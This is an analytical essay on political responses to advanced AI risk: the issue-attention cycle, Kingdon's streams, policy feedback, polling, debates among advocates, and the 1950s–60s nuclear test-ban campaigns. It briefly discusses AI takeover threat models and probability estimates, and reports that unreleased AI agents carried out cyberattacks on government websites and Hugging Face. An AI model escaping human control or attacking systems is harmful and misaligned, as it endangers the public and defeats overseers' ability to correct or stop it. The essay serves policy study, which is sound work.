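# Political responses to advanced AI risk: organised politics, regulation and public alarm

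## What alarm, organisation and institutional rules mean in AI politics

Political responses to advanced AI risk are what governments, companies, campaigners and voters do because they think the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, or to stop others from acting on that belief. These responses include open letters, summits, lobbying, statutes and election spending, and most of them date from 2023 or later. Some people who want governments to act think that lasting policy comes from political organisation and enforceable rules, and that public fear fades or produces bad law. Others reply that legislators don't act on a technical subject until the public is afraid.

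The danger they have in mind takes two main forms. An AI system might escape human control and pursue goals its makers did not intend, with nobody able to correct it or shut it down. Or people might use AI to cause mass harm, for example by building a weapon. Experts disagree about how large either danger is, and some doubt that the first exists. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text from each of three camps, though it does not measure how many experts hold each view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on extinction risk, expects an AI much more capable than humans to wipe humanity out unless its goals match ours, and wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance and sees regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute rejects both forecasts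 and wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, who should have the right to refuse it.

### The terms

Alarm means a rapid rise in public fear of a danger, whether or not it is warranted. The usual AI example is the spring of 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March, and within weeks thousands of people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

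Panic is alarm that is out of proportion to the evidence, or that demands action with no worked-out remedy. Calling alarm panic is a judgement, often used to attack the other side, so it should be attributed to whoever makes it. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, Andreessen dismisses caution about AI as irrational and links it to Frankenstein and the Terminator, which amounts to a charge of panic. MIRI's staff, by contrast, complain that researchers do not take the technology seriously enough.

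Organised politics is sustained work by groups with members, money, staff and a stated demand. They lobby, build coalitions, sue and fight elections. Companies do this as readily as campaigners. For example, Leading the Future, a super PAC funded partly by Andreessen's venture firm, works against candidates who favour strict AI laws. A super PAC is a United States political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

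An institutional rule is a binding requirement that someone is responsible for enforcing. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one, because the European Commission can fine makers of general-purpose AI models for breaking it.

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters and politicians compared with other issues, regardless of their opinion on it. If someone tells a pollster that AI needs strict rules but votes based on grocery prices, they have a clear opinion about AI, but the issue has low salience for them.

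A rule is durable if it survives a change of government, a loss of public attention and an organised attempt to repeal it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### How hard each instrument is to undo

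Governments can respond to a danger with anything from a press release to a treaty. The table lists these responses from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | Nothing; a government can simply ignore it | The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in November 2023 |
| Voluntary accord | A company or government stops complying, at some cost to its reputation | The safety commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 |
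| Executive order | A president's signature | Biden's order of October 2023 |
| Statute | A new vote of the legislature, and in most American cases the executive's signature too | The European Union's AI Act |
| Treaty | Withdrawal by one state after another, usually with notice and a diplomatic price | The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 |

The order is a rule of thumb, and it is least reliable at the top. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months' notice, which is much easier than getting a repeal through Congress. Congress can override American state statutes by pre-emption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, so people who had no part in passing a state law can end it. The form of a rule determines only how many people must agree to reverse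 it. Political scientists have written more about how strongly people want to reverse it.

### The issue-attention cycle

The claim that alarm fades usually goes back to the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972). Downs was writing about Americans' sudden enthusiasm for the environment, and thought that most domestic problems pass through the same five stages. In the first, experts may worry but the public does not, often when conditions are at their worst. In the second, a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery" and euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people learn that a solution would take money and also sacrifices by large groups, because the arrangements that cause the problem provide benefits to somebody, "often to millions". In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others suppress a threatening thought,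 others get bored, and attention shifts to a newer issue. In the fifth, the problem gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought only some problems went this way, and that these tend to share three features: most people do not suffer from them directly, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problems do not stay exciting for long. A future AI catastrophe has the first feature in an extreme form, since nobody has suffered from it yet. It also has the second, given how many people use AI and how much money investors have put into it. Whether it has the third is less clear, because AI keeps making news, and that may hold attention in a way that rural poverty never did.

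People who cite Downs against alarm tend to leave out his fifth stage. He wrote that governments may create new institutions and programmes during the burst of interest, and that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded for the War on Poverty and was still running when poverty received less news coverage.

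Downs relied on his impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked them against 2,071 cases in which United States federal bodies were founded, replaced or abolished between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had one clear peak decade; for the environment, two thirds of all activity fell in the 1970s. Peaks came during the height of public concern or just after it. Where the data allowed a comparison, activity in the decades after the peak was on average 66 per cent higher than before it. Housing was an exception, with 16 changes in the 1930s and about 16 a decade from 1950 on. Founding or reorganising an agency is evidence that a government was busy, but little evidence of whether it solved anything.

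They also noticed that Downs never made clear whether the public discovers the cost before or after the government acts. If the discovery comes afterwards, the enthusiasm has already produced agencies with budgets and staff, which will not close themselves down when interest drops. If it comes first, there may be no new agencies to persist. Whether alarm about AI has a lasting effect therefore depends a lot on how quickly a legislature can act.

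### Problems, proposals and openings

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on a study of the federal government to propose why some bursts of attention lead to a lasting agency and others lead to nothing. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains his theory in detail. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently of one another.

In the first stream, problems compete for attention. A focusing event, meaning a sudden accident or disclosure, can push a problem to the front, but attention seldom lasts unless the event confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". In the second, officials, academics and interest-group analysts slowly circulate proposals and trim them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. The third stream, politics, concerns whether the people in power have a motive to act.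 Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) includes elections, changes in public mood and a newly appointed judge among its examples.

Policy changes when the three meet, in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Most windows close before anybody uses them. Attention shifts faster than people can draft a proposal, so the proposal usually has to exist before the crisis. This is why, in Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that politicians may keep paying attention to a problem only when they know that a solution is available.

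Applied to AI, Kingdon's model partly supports both those who stress alarm and those who stress organisation. Alarm can open a window for legislation that years of drafting would not. But if no bill is ready when a frightening accident happens, the result may be little more than a few hearings, and if one is ready, it may belong to a company that wants weaker rules. The model is better as a checklist than as a forecast, because once a law has passed, it is nearly always possible to find a window it passed through. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether anyone can turn the "flexible metaphor" into something testable.

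### Why laws unravel after they pass

Downs and Kingdon mostly explain how a law comes about. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2008) asked why some reforms lasted after they passed while opponents quietly reversed or wore down the rest. The book follows reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading and government purchasing, among others. Patashnik argues that the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and changed the politics that followed.

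This is called policy feedback. A law creates groups that gain from it and defend it, or groups that lose by it and attack it. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, a tremendous political success, although it never led to coverage for other groups as some of its sponsors had hoped. Congress repealed a 1988 reform of the programme after the older people it was meant to help protested. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's summary of Patashnik's account, they objected to paying premiums at once for benefits that would arrive later.

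Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts ask whether a proposal can win enough votes to pass but rarely ask whether it will build a constituency afterwards. They want analysts to judge in advance whether a law's feedback will reinforce or undermine it. Their case study is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

An AI safety statute appears likely to be self-undermining. Its costs fall immediately on a handful of rich companies that know exactly what they are paying, while its main benefit, a disaster prevented, is invisible to voters. The timing resembles that of the 1988 Medicare reform, but the payers are far fewer and much better funded. A statute might still acquire defenders: auditors who earn a living from it, a regulator's staff, or companies that already comply and want their rivals to bear the same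 cost. Whether such groups form, and how quickly, is worth checking in each case.

### Wide support and few rules

Opinion polls seem favourable to AI regulation. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey from spring 2025 in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 per cent preferred speed. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans. *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which reports a Gallup survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about its effect on jobs and the economy had fallen from the year before.

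Politicians do not have to act on figures like these. Gallup's 80 per cent comes from asking people to choose between safety and speed, not from asking how much AI mattered to them compared with wages or immigration. Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted. Agreement fell when the questions became more specific. Although 97 per cent said that AI should be subject to rules, only 54 per cent wanted the government to write them, and 53 per cent wanted companies to write a shared set. More people, 72 per cent, wanted independent experts to test models before release. And 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which gives a legislator who opposes a safety bill a popular argument.

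Pre-emption is a clearer example because the public has a view on a live proposal. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, while 70 per cent wanted states to keep some authority. The institute favours regulation, so its wording calls for some caution, but wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even so, proposals to bar state laws have kept coming back in Washington. In Kingdon's terms, a favourable public mood is part of one stream, and somebody still has to supply a bill and make it politically damaging to ignore.

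Five questions follow for any campaign against a danger, whether the danger is AI or something older.

1. How strong was the alarm? Polls on fear give part of the answer, and salience gives the rest.
2. Who was organised, and what did they demand? This includes the opponents.
3. What rule followed, and who enforced it?
4. Did it last? A rule that has never faced a hostile government or a serious repeal campaign has not yet given an answer.
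5. Did it reduce the danger? This is the hardest of the five, because a law can be strict, popular and permanent and still miss the thing people were afraid of, and because a catastrophe that never came might never have been coming.

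## The arguments for and against relying on organised politics

People who want governments to act on AI are usually arguing about three separate questions at once: which rule to seek, how to organise for it, and what to tell the public. For example, someone might seek a worldwide ban through private meetings with ministers, or want only modest testing rules but think voters must be frightened before governments will adopt them.

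### Which rule to seek

The most demanding case for law comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly more capable than humans, and building one would probably kill everyone on Earth.
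2. A ban therefore has to hold everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there would kill people in every other country too.
3. Stopping one executive, researcher or company changes little, because rivals would hire the staff and buy the chips.
4. Partial success is worth little. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, only delay everyone's death slightly.
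5. So the only thing that can work is force that applies to everybody and that people can predict and avoid, which means international law.

Yudkowsky's proposed ban would confine the specialised chips used for large AI systems to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country defied the ban and diplomacy failed, the other signatories would destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. He thinks private violence fails even if one has no moral objection to it, because an attack on one company leaves the others running and turns the public and politicians against the attacker's cause. This argument does not depend on nonviolent movements generally doing better, a claim several of his readers disputed.

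The case for relying on organised politics depends partly on what the main danger from AI is, and experts disagree about that. If the main danger is that people will use AI to build weapons, a national law is worth having even on its own, because each model with better safeguards removes some of the danger.

The claim about replacement seems right for individuals. As Yudkowsky says, if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would replace him. The claim is less clearly right for countries. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that the machines they need depend on a handful of factories. If so, the United States could probably slow AI development worldwide for a while by regulating its own companies and restricting chip exports.

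Yudkowsky's fourth step assumes that extra time achieves little without a full ban. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, disagrees in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), citing estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as it is, and about 19 per cent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown, up from his earlier estimate of 7 per cent for the second case. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, each step towards stricter control helps.

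Yudkowsky's main precedent for a ban on superintelligence is that states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship. At least nine countries now have nuclear weapons, which is a decent result for non-proliferation, but on his own premises a ban on superintelligence that failed as often would kill everyone. He could reply that large data centres are easier to find and destroy than a weapons programme. That is plausible today, though it would stop being true if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with much less hardware.

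Others want a much narrower rule. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026), by Mark MacCarthy and David Beier, responds to incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI companies' experiments led to cyberattacks on government websites and outside firms, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The models had not been released, so a law that applied only to products on the market would not have covered them. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee scientific protocols for AI research. A single country could pass such a law next year, but it would do little about Yudkowsky's Icelandic data centre, and he would probably consider it irrelevant.

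### How to organise for it

Yudkowsky says little about how legislatures would come to pass his law. Kuperman's *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a reply from the same month, addresses this question. Kuperman is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI threatens extinction, but argues that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a political movement. He thinks many people on LessWrong, the forum where both essays appeared, expect politicians to work out the danger for themselves after some shocking event. He argues that this won't happen, citing three popular policies that Congress failed to enact, though all three cases are more complicated than he presents them.

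According to Kuperman, majorities of Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, yet it was still illegal under federal law when he wrote. He doesn't discuss the states, where voters in Colorado and Washington legalised it by ballot initiative in 2012. About half the states now allow it, many by the same route. Organised campaigns changed these laws without Congress, which supports his argument better than the federal stalemate does. This route is less useful for AI, at least for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's second step, because a state can't keep out a superintelligence built elsewhere.

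**The Cuba embargo.** Kuperman says that a plurality of Americans have wanted to end the embargo since 1999, and blames "legislative inertia" for its survival. But Congress had acted to preserve it in 1996 by passing the Helms-Burton Act, which wrote the embargo into statute so that no president could lift it alone. Many Cuban American voters in Florida, then a swing state, cared intensely about the embargo, while the issue had low salience for most people who opposed it. The case shows that a small organised group can beat a larger indifferent one, which is as encouraging for AI companies as it is for AI safety campaigners.

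**Asbestos.** Kuperman concedes that polling on asbestos is lacking, so this is not really a case of Congress ignoring a known majority. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, under a 1976 law. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it chose the least burdensome way to regulate. The regulator had been willing to act, but lost because of how legislators had worded the statute. Congress removed the least-burdensome test in 2016, the year Kuperman says it first gave the agency full authority over asbestos. He says the agency banned chrysotile, a common form, only in 2024. Lawsuits by sick workers had already driven the manufacturer Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982, and American use of asbestos collapsed decades before the 2024 ban.

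I think the examples establish that popularity alone doesn't produce federal law.

They can't show that electoral pressure produces it, because no national electoral campaign won in any of them.

Kuperman also argues that even leading researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that politicians know less than they do and hear more from lobbyists. Opponents of regulation have already pledged large sums for elections. He wants to elect different politicians, and links to a site promoting Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for president. One reader replied that a 10 per cent chance of persuading whoever wins is better than a 1 per cent chance of electing an ally. Kuperman answered that campaigners can do both, and that politicians will not care until it is obvious that voters do. The reader's objection weakens the case for a Moskovitz candidacy more than it weakens Kuperman's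 general argument.

Steve Newman made the case for patience three years earlier, in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023). He thought panic was a poor strategy because the problem would last for years and nobody yet had a solution to enact. He wanted campaigners to build organisations first, so that these could form relationships with politicians and their staff and use them once technical solutions arrived. He also thought small early laws would help, even if they did little about the large risks, because they would get people used to the idea that AI needs regulating. For example, if engineers found a reliable way to watermark AI-generated content, governments could require it.

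Newman acknowledged that the comparison with climate change has limits. Clean energy became cheap enough that even people who don't care about the climate buy it, and he doubted that safe AI would ever have that advantage over unsafe AI. Successes would also be hard to see, since a year without a catastrophe is not news. He also assumed that AI would cause only familiar kinds of disruption for the next few years. The incidents of summer 2026 make that assumption seem less reliable than it did in 2023.

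CeSIA's head shares Newman's interest in relationships but wants to move faster. He argues that the field already knows many useful safety measures that companies don't apply. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gives its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. That gap supports his argument, though a score of only 59 also suggests that there is plenty left to work out.

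He describes political will as developing in four stages: a policymaker learns that serious people are worried, becomes convinced, pushes for action, and finally pushes for it at some personal cost. He counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and about three who have reached the last stage. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", though a reader who searched more broadly found that about 7 per cent raised loss of control in some form.

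He runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and says readers should discount his view accordingly. He distinguishes persuading officials from making them lose votes if they don't act, and is mostly concerned with persuasion, while Wiblin and Kuperman are mostly concerned with electoral pressure. Wiblin thinks the public already agrees that AI is moving too fast but doesn't yet treat it as a priority.

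### Whether to involve the public

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks making AI a priority for voters could go badly wrong. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), he argues that once an issue matters a lot to voters, policy details stop mattering. He expects people to blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason. He also expects politicians to attach AI to whatever they already campaign on, so that whether a safety bill passes will depend on how voters feel about the economy or big corporations. His example is the data centre bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers a poor version of a bad idea.

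Leicht divides policy work into two categories. In one, advocates "ride the dragon", which means they accept that an issue will be prominent and prepare for it. This suits issues that will become prominent anyway, such as job losses, and measures that cannot pass without public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution. Leicht argues that advocates should have workable proposals ready that a populist politician would gladly adopt. Prominence also helps advocates block bills, since people who agree on nothing else can oppose the same bill.

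Leicht puts safety rules for frontier AI and international treaties in the other category, work that avoids attention. These need precision, and he thinks a slightly wrong version can do more harm than good. For instance, a heavy-handed rule might lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He wants advocates and industry to settle such rules quietly, and even to use political spending to encourage politicians to talk about something else.

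This delays the public's say, and Leicht admits that the democratic objection "keeps me up, too". He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge the record. He would give them until at least the next presidential election. But voters can't judge a record that both sides have paid to keep out of the news. *AI and Democratic Publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, criticises technocrats more generally for wanting cool reasoning to replace "the jostle of politics".

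In practice, companies may also have little reason to compromise quietly if they could have no rules at all. Leicht replies that they should fear the harsher laws an angry public would bring. But then his quiet negotiation works only if somebody else makes that threat credible. He seems to accept this, and tells advocates to force compromise by using populism without hastening its arrival. It is hard to see how everyone could follow that advice at once.

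Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts, rejects the worry behind Leicht's position. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), she complains that people treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything if awakened. She considers involving the public "not very dangerous". She also thinks that regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little, that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident, and that a society that stopped AI development could easily start again.

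Grace's argument is strong if the chance of catastrophe is high and bad rules mostly cause delay. Leicht's example of companies keeping models in-house directly challenges the second condition, because a rule that led them to do this could leave development running at full speed out of sight. The summer incidents involved unreleased models, so the concern is plausible. It is a reason to draft rules carefully, but much less clearly a reason to keep voters out of the process, since a bill backed by a noisy campaign can still be well drafted.

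Leicht is more persuasive in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, which gives three reasons why campaigners shouldn't just wait for a disaster to make everyone take AI risk seriously.

- The shock may never come in a useful form. Safeguards may stop the small harms that would have served as warnings, and leave only determined attackers who can do enormous damage. Near misses rarely make headlines, and job losses may build up too slowly to cause a crisis.
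- People may not realise that AI was involved. An AI-assisted cyberattack can look like the work of unusually good hackers, and by the time investigators know better, legislators have moved on.
- The shock may favour the wrong policy. A scandal over faked videos would bring rules on faked videos, and politicians would have taken their positions by the time something worse happened.

He compares this to France's Maginot Line, a response to German rearmament that was designed for the previous war. CeSIA's head reaches the same conclusion from experience. He says most policymakers did not start taking AI risk seriously after Mythos, an Anthropic model able to find serious security flaws in widely used software. In his meetings with ministers' staff, Mythos helped him raise cybersecurity but not the larger risks, and even then they asked whether it was just hype. He says his own organisation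 was also too slow to use the opportunity.

The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception to Leicht's second reason, because people quickly learned that AI agents were responsible. It also led to at least one specific proposal, from MacCarthy and Beier.

### What to say

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue against campaigning on job losses or AI-assisted terrorism when one's real fear is extinction. They say that listeners notice when an advocate is holding something back, and that doing so is probably unnecessary because many officials respond well to hearing the fear stated bluntly. They also argue that rules aimed at lesser problems won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to lead people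 gradually from familiar worries to the main one.

The evidence for the second point is mostly Soares's own conversations. He recalls a dinner where people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI systems that improve themselves and wipe out humanity. However, the officials who have dinner with Soares are not a random sample of officials. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he makes the stronger claim that softened messages have probably already done harm.

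CeSIA's head describes an example of this softening, in which about ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. Most of them had publicly called for red lines on AI, but the group worried that officials would stop reading at the mention of a danger they didn't believe in. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

Others think extinction is a bad argument to open with. A technology founder argues in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) that extinction risk moves people less than concrete harms in their own lives. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and offer no path to realistic policy.

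These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Soares objects to hiding a belief and the founder to leading with it. A campaigner could open with job losses, if they really worry her, and then say plainly that she also fears extinction. Experiments could test which opening works better. Soares's third point concerns the resulting law, since a campaign that talks only about terrorism will probably get a law about terrorism.

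### Organisation may be too slow

One objection to Newman's climate comparison is that a movement as slow as the climate one could come too late for AI. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, and governments adopted the Paris Agreement 36 years later, in 2015. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but added that they might not.

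The number of members of Congress discussing loss of control is a rough measure of how fast opinion is moving. CeSIA's head says it has doubled about every five and a half months, but he also says it rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40 in mid-2026, which implies a doubling time closer to a year. At the slower rate, a majority of Congress would have mentioned the subject after a little under three years, but mentioning it is a much smaller step than voting for a strict law.

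Newman replied in 2023 that if safety work can't keep up, regulation will have to slow AI down. This is fair, but somebody has to pass that regulation quickly. A better reply draws on Kingdon's point that proposals usually have to exist before a crisis. Organisation takes years to build, but a group that already has a draft bill and knows the relevant committee staff can move in weeks. Small groups sometimes get results quickly too. According to CeSIA's head, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence.

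He also notes that diplomats created the International Atomic Energy Agency in four years. That is right if one counts from President Eisenhower's proposal in 1953, but the proposal itself came eight years after Hiroshima. If the most alarming forecasts are correct, none of these replies is adequate, and the remaining hope is a sudden government intervention. Organised groups can prepare for one, but they can't control when it happens.

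In *Memo* (November 2026), Grace proposes organising public alarm through Firebell, a group whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then spread the word, in some versions by ringing bells. Unlike most public alarm, it would have an organised membership. It is less clear what Firebell would ask of governments, and CeSIA's head, who is sympathetic to raising awareness, thinks such efforts backfire mainly by raising awareness without making concrete demands.

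### Industry may capture the rules

Capture means that a law or regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. AI companies are richer and better organised than their critics, so relying on organised politics may favour them. CeSIA's head cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with industry (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meetings are a crude measure of influence, but the seven-to-one gap between industry and civil society is large enough to take seriously.

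Companies can also try to influence public opinion. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (September 2026) that industry insiders and political groups have been amplifying online attacks on people who warn about AI. The attackers make a capture argument too, claiming that safety campaigns exist to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. That argument is harder to dismiss because leading companies do try to shape legislation. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five things that AI legislation should include. Amodei may well be sincere. Readers can check by comparing the burden his proposals would place on Anthropic and on a smaller rival, and by asking who would enforce them.

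Leicht thinks people exaggerate the imbalance. He says advocates of regulation, unlike poor charities fighting the tobacco industry, have money and good connections in Washington. That may be true, but it looks less true in Brussels. The capture objection is also a stronger argument against quiet negotiation than against electoral politics, since a company's lobbyists have their greatest advantage in private meetings. The founder who dislikes opening with extinction likewise says that votes beat money once a fight becomes public.

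Votes help less once a law has passed and the work moves to regulators and company lawyers. CeSIA's head fears that even companies that plainly break the European Union's AI Act could face no meaningful penalties. Katalina Hernandez, who has run a corporate AI compliance programme, writes in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (October 2026) that the professionals who implement the rules need to understand the technology. She helped train 19 senior lawyers and risk managers from 12 jurisdictions in September 2026. People in such jobs can write stricter contracts and question suppliers' safety claims, whether or not the public is paying attention.

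## Nuclear weapons: the test ban of 1963 and the Freeze campaign of the 1980s

Fear of nuclear weapons spread through the United States twice during the Cold War, and both times organised groups turned it into a demand on the government. Around 1960 they wanted an end to nuclear tests, and in 1963 they got a treaty that ended some of them. In the early 1980s the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. No treaty did that, but in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about whether the campaign contributed to that agreement.

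### Fallout, milk and teeth

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The yield was about 15 megatons, almost double what the designers had predicted, and fallout (radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion) covered a much larger area than they expected. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and gave the crew radiation sickness, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts.

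Within a few years, fallout had reached the American food supply. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes radioactive rain falling on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 appearing in wheat and milk in 1959. The body treats strontium-90 much like calcium and stores it in bones and teeth, so growing children who drink milk are especially exposed. Researchers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, and gathered 320,000 over 12 years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

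Some of this fear was warranted. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine, another ingredient of fallout that gets into milk, might cause thyroid cancer in about 10,000 to 75,000 Americans. *Next Time, Listen to Mother*, an opinion piece in the *Los Angeles Times* that year, gives the figure as at least 75,000, which was the top of the institute's range.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, launched in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement calling on every country to suspend nuclear testing at once. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, wrote the advertisement, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. By 1958 SANE had about 25,000 members. Its skilful publicity included an advertisement that showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known children's doctor, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried".

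President Eisenhower noticed the change in opinion at home and abroad. According to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, he told weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", and his secretary of state warned him that the political damage from more testing would outweigh the military gain. In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. Public pressure was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union had already announced a conditional halt, and an international meeting of experts had concluded that monitoring stations could verify a ban (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

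By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the pause in nuclear testing to continue. But Boyer notes that opposition to testing fell whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse and rose when they improved. People feared both the bomb and the Russians, and in a crisis their fear of the Russians could outweigh their fear of the bomb.

### Women Strike for Peace

The pause in testing was a voluntary agreement, and it ended as soon as one government stopped complying. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. On 30 October the Soviets set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year.

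On 1 November 1961, women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a one-day strike against the arms race. Organisers estimated that 50,000 took part, a number the movement's own historian could not verify. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) describes how the illustrator Dagmar Wilson and a few friends arranged it in under six weeks, using phone trees and chain letters. Many of the women belonged to SANE and found it hierarchical and slow. Accusations of communist sympathies had also damaged SANE, so the new group, Women Strike for Peace, kept no membership list that a congressional committee could demand.

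Women Strike for Peace concentrated on the contamination of milk by nuclear fallout. Under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison", the group told families how to use powdered milk and encouraged them to threaten to cancel deliveries unless dairies dealt with the contamination. In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of the women to question them about communist influence. The hearing made the committee look foolish. Supporters filled the room with their children and handed roses to the witnesses, and the first witness testified that mothers putting breakfast on the table saw strontium-90 along with the cereal.

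Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, rather than arms control officials, with persuading Kennedy to seek a test ban. Wiesner was in a position to know, and insiders don't often give outsiders the credit. But Kennedy and the British prime minister had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, two months before the women's strike. The women can't have given Kennedy the idea, though they may have made him more willing to take political risks for it.

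### From the missile crisis to the Senate

The Soviet Union rejected that proposal, and negotiations for a complete ban had been stuck for years over inspections. In the early 1960s, monitoring stations abroad could detect atmospheric explosions but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies.

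In October 1962 the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and afterwards both leaders wanted to reduce tensions. Cousins became a go-between. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Looking Back*, describes him meeting Kennedy in November and then the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for more than three hours in December. Five days later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more, and Khrushchev felt betrayed because he thought he had been promised the lower number. Cousins went back in April 1963 and spent six hours calming him down. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviet people an end to the Cold War, and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June.

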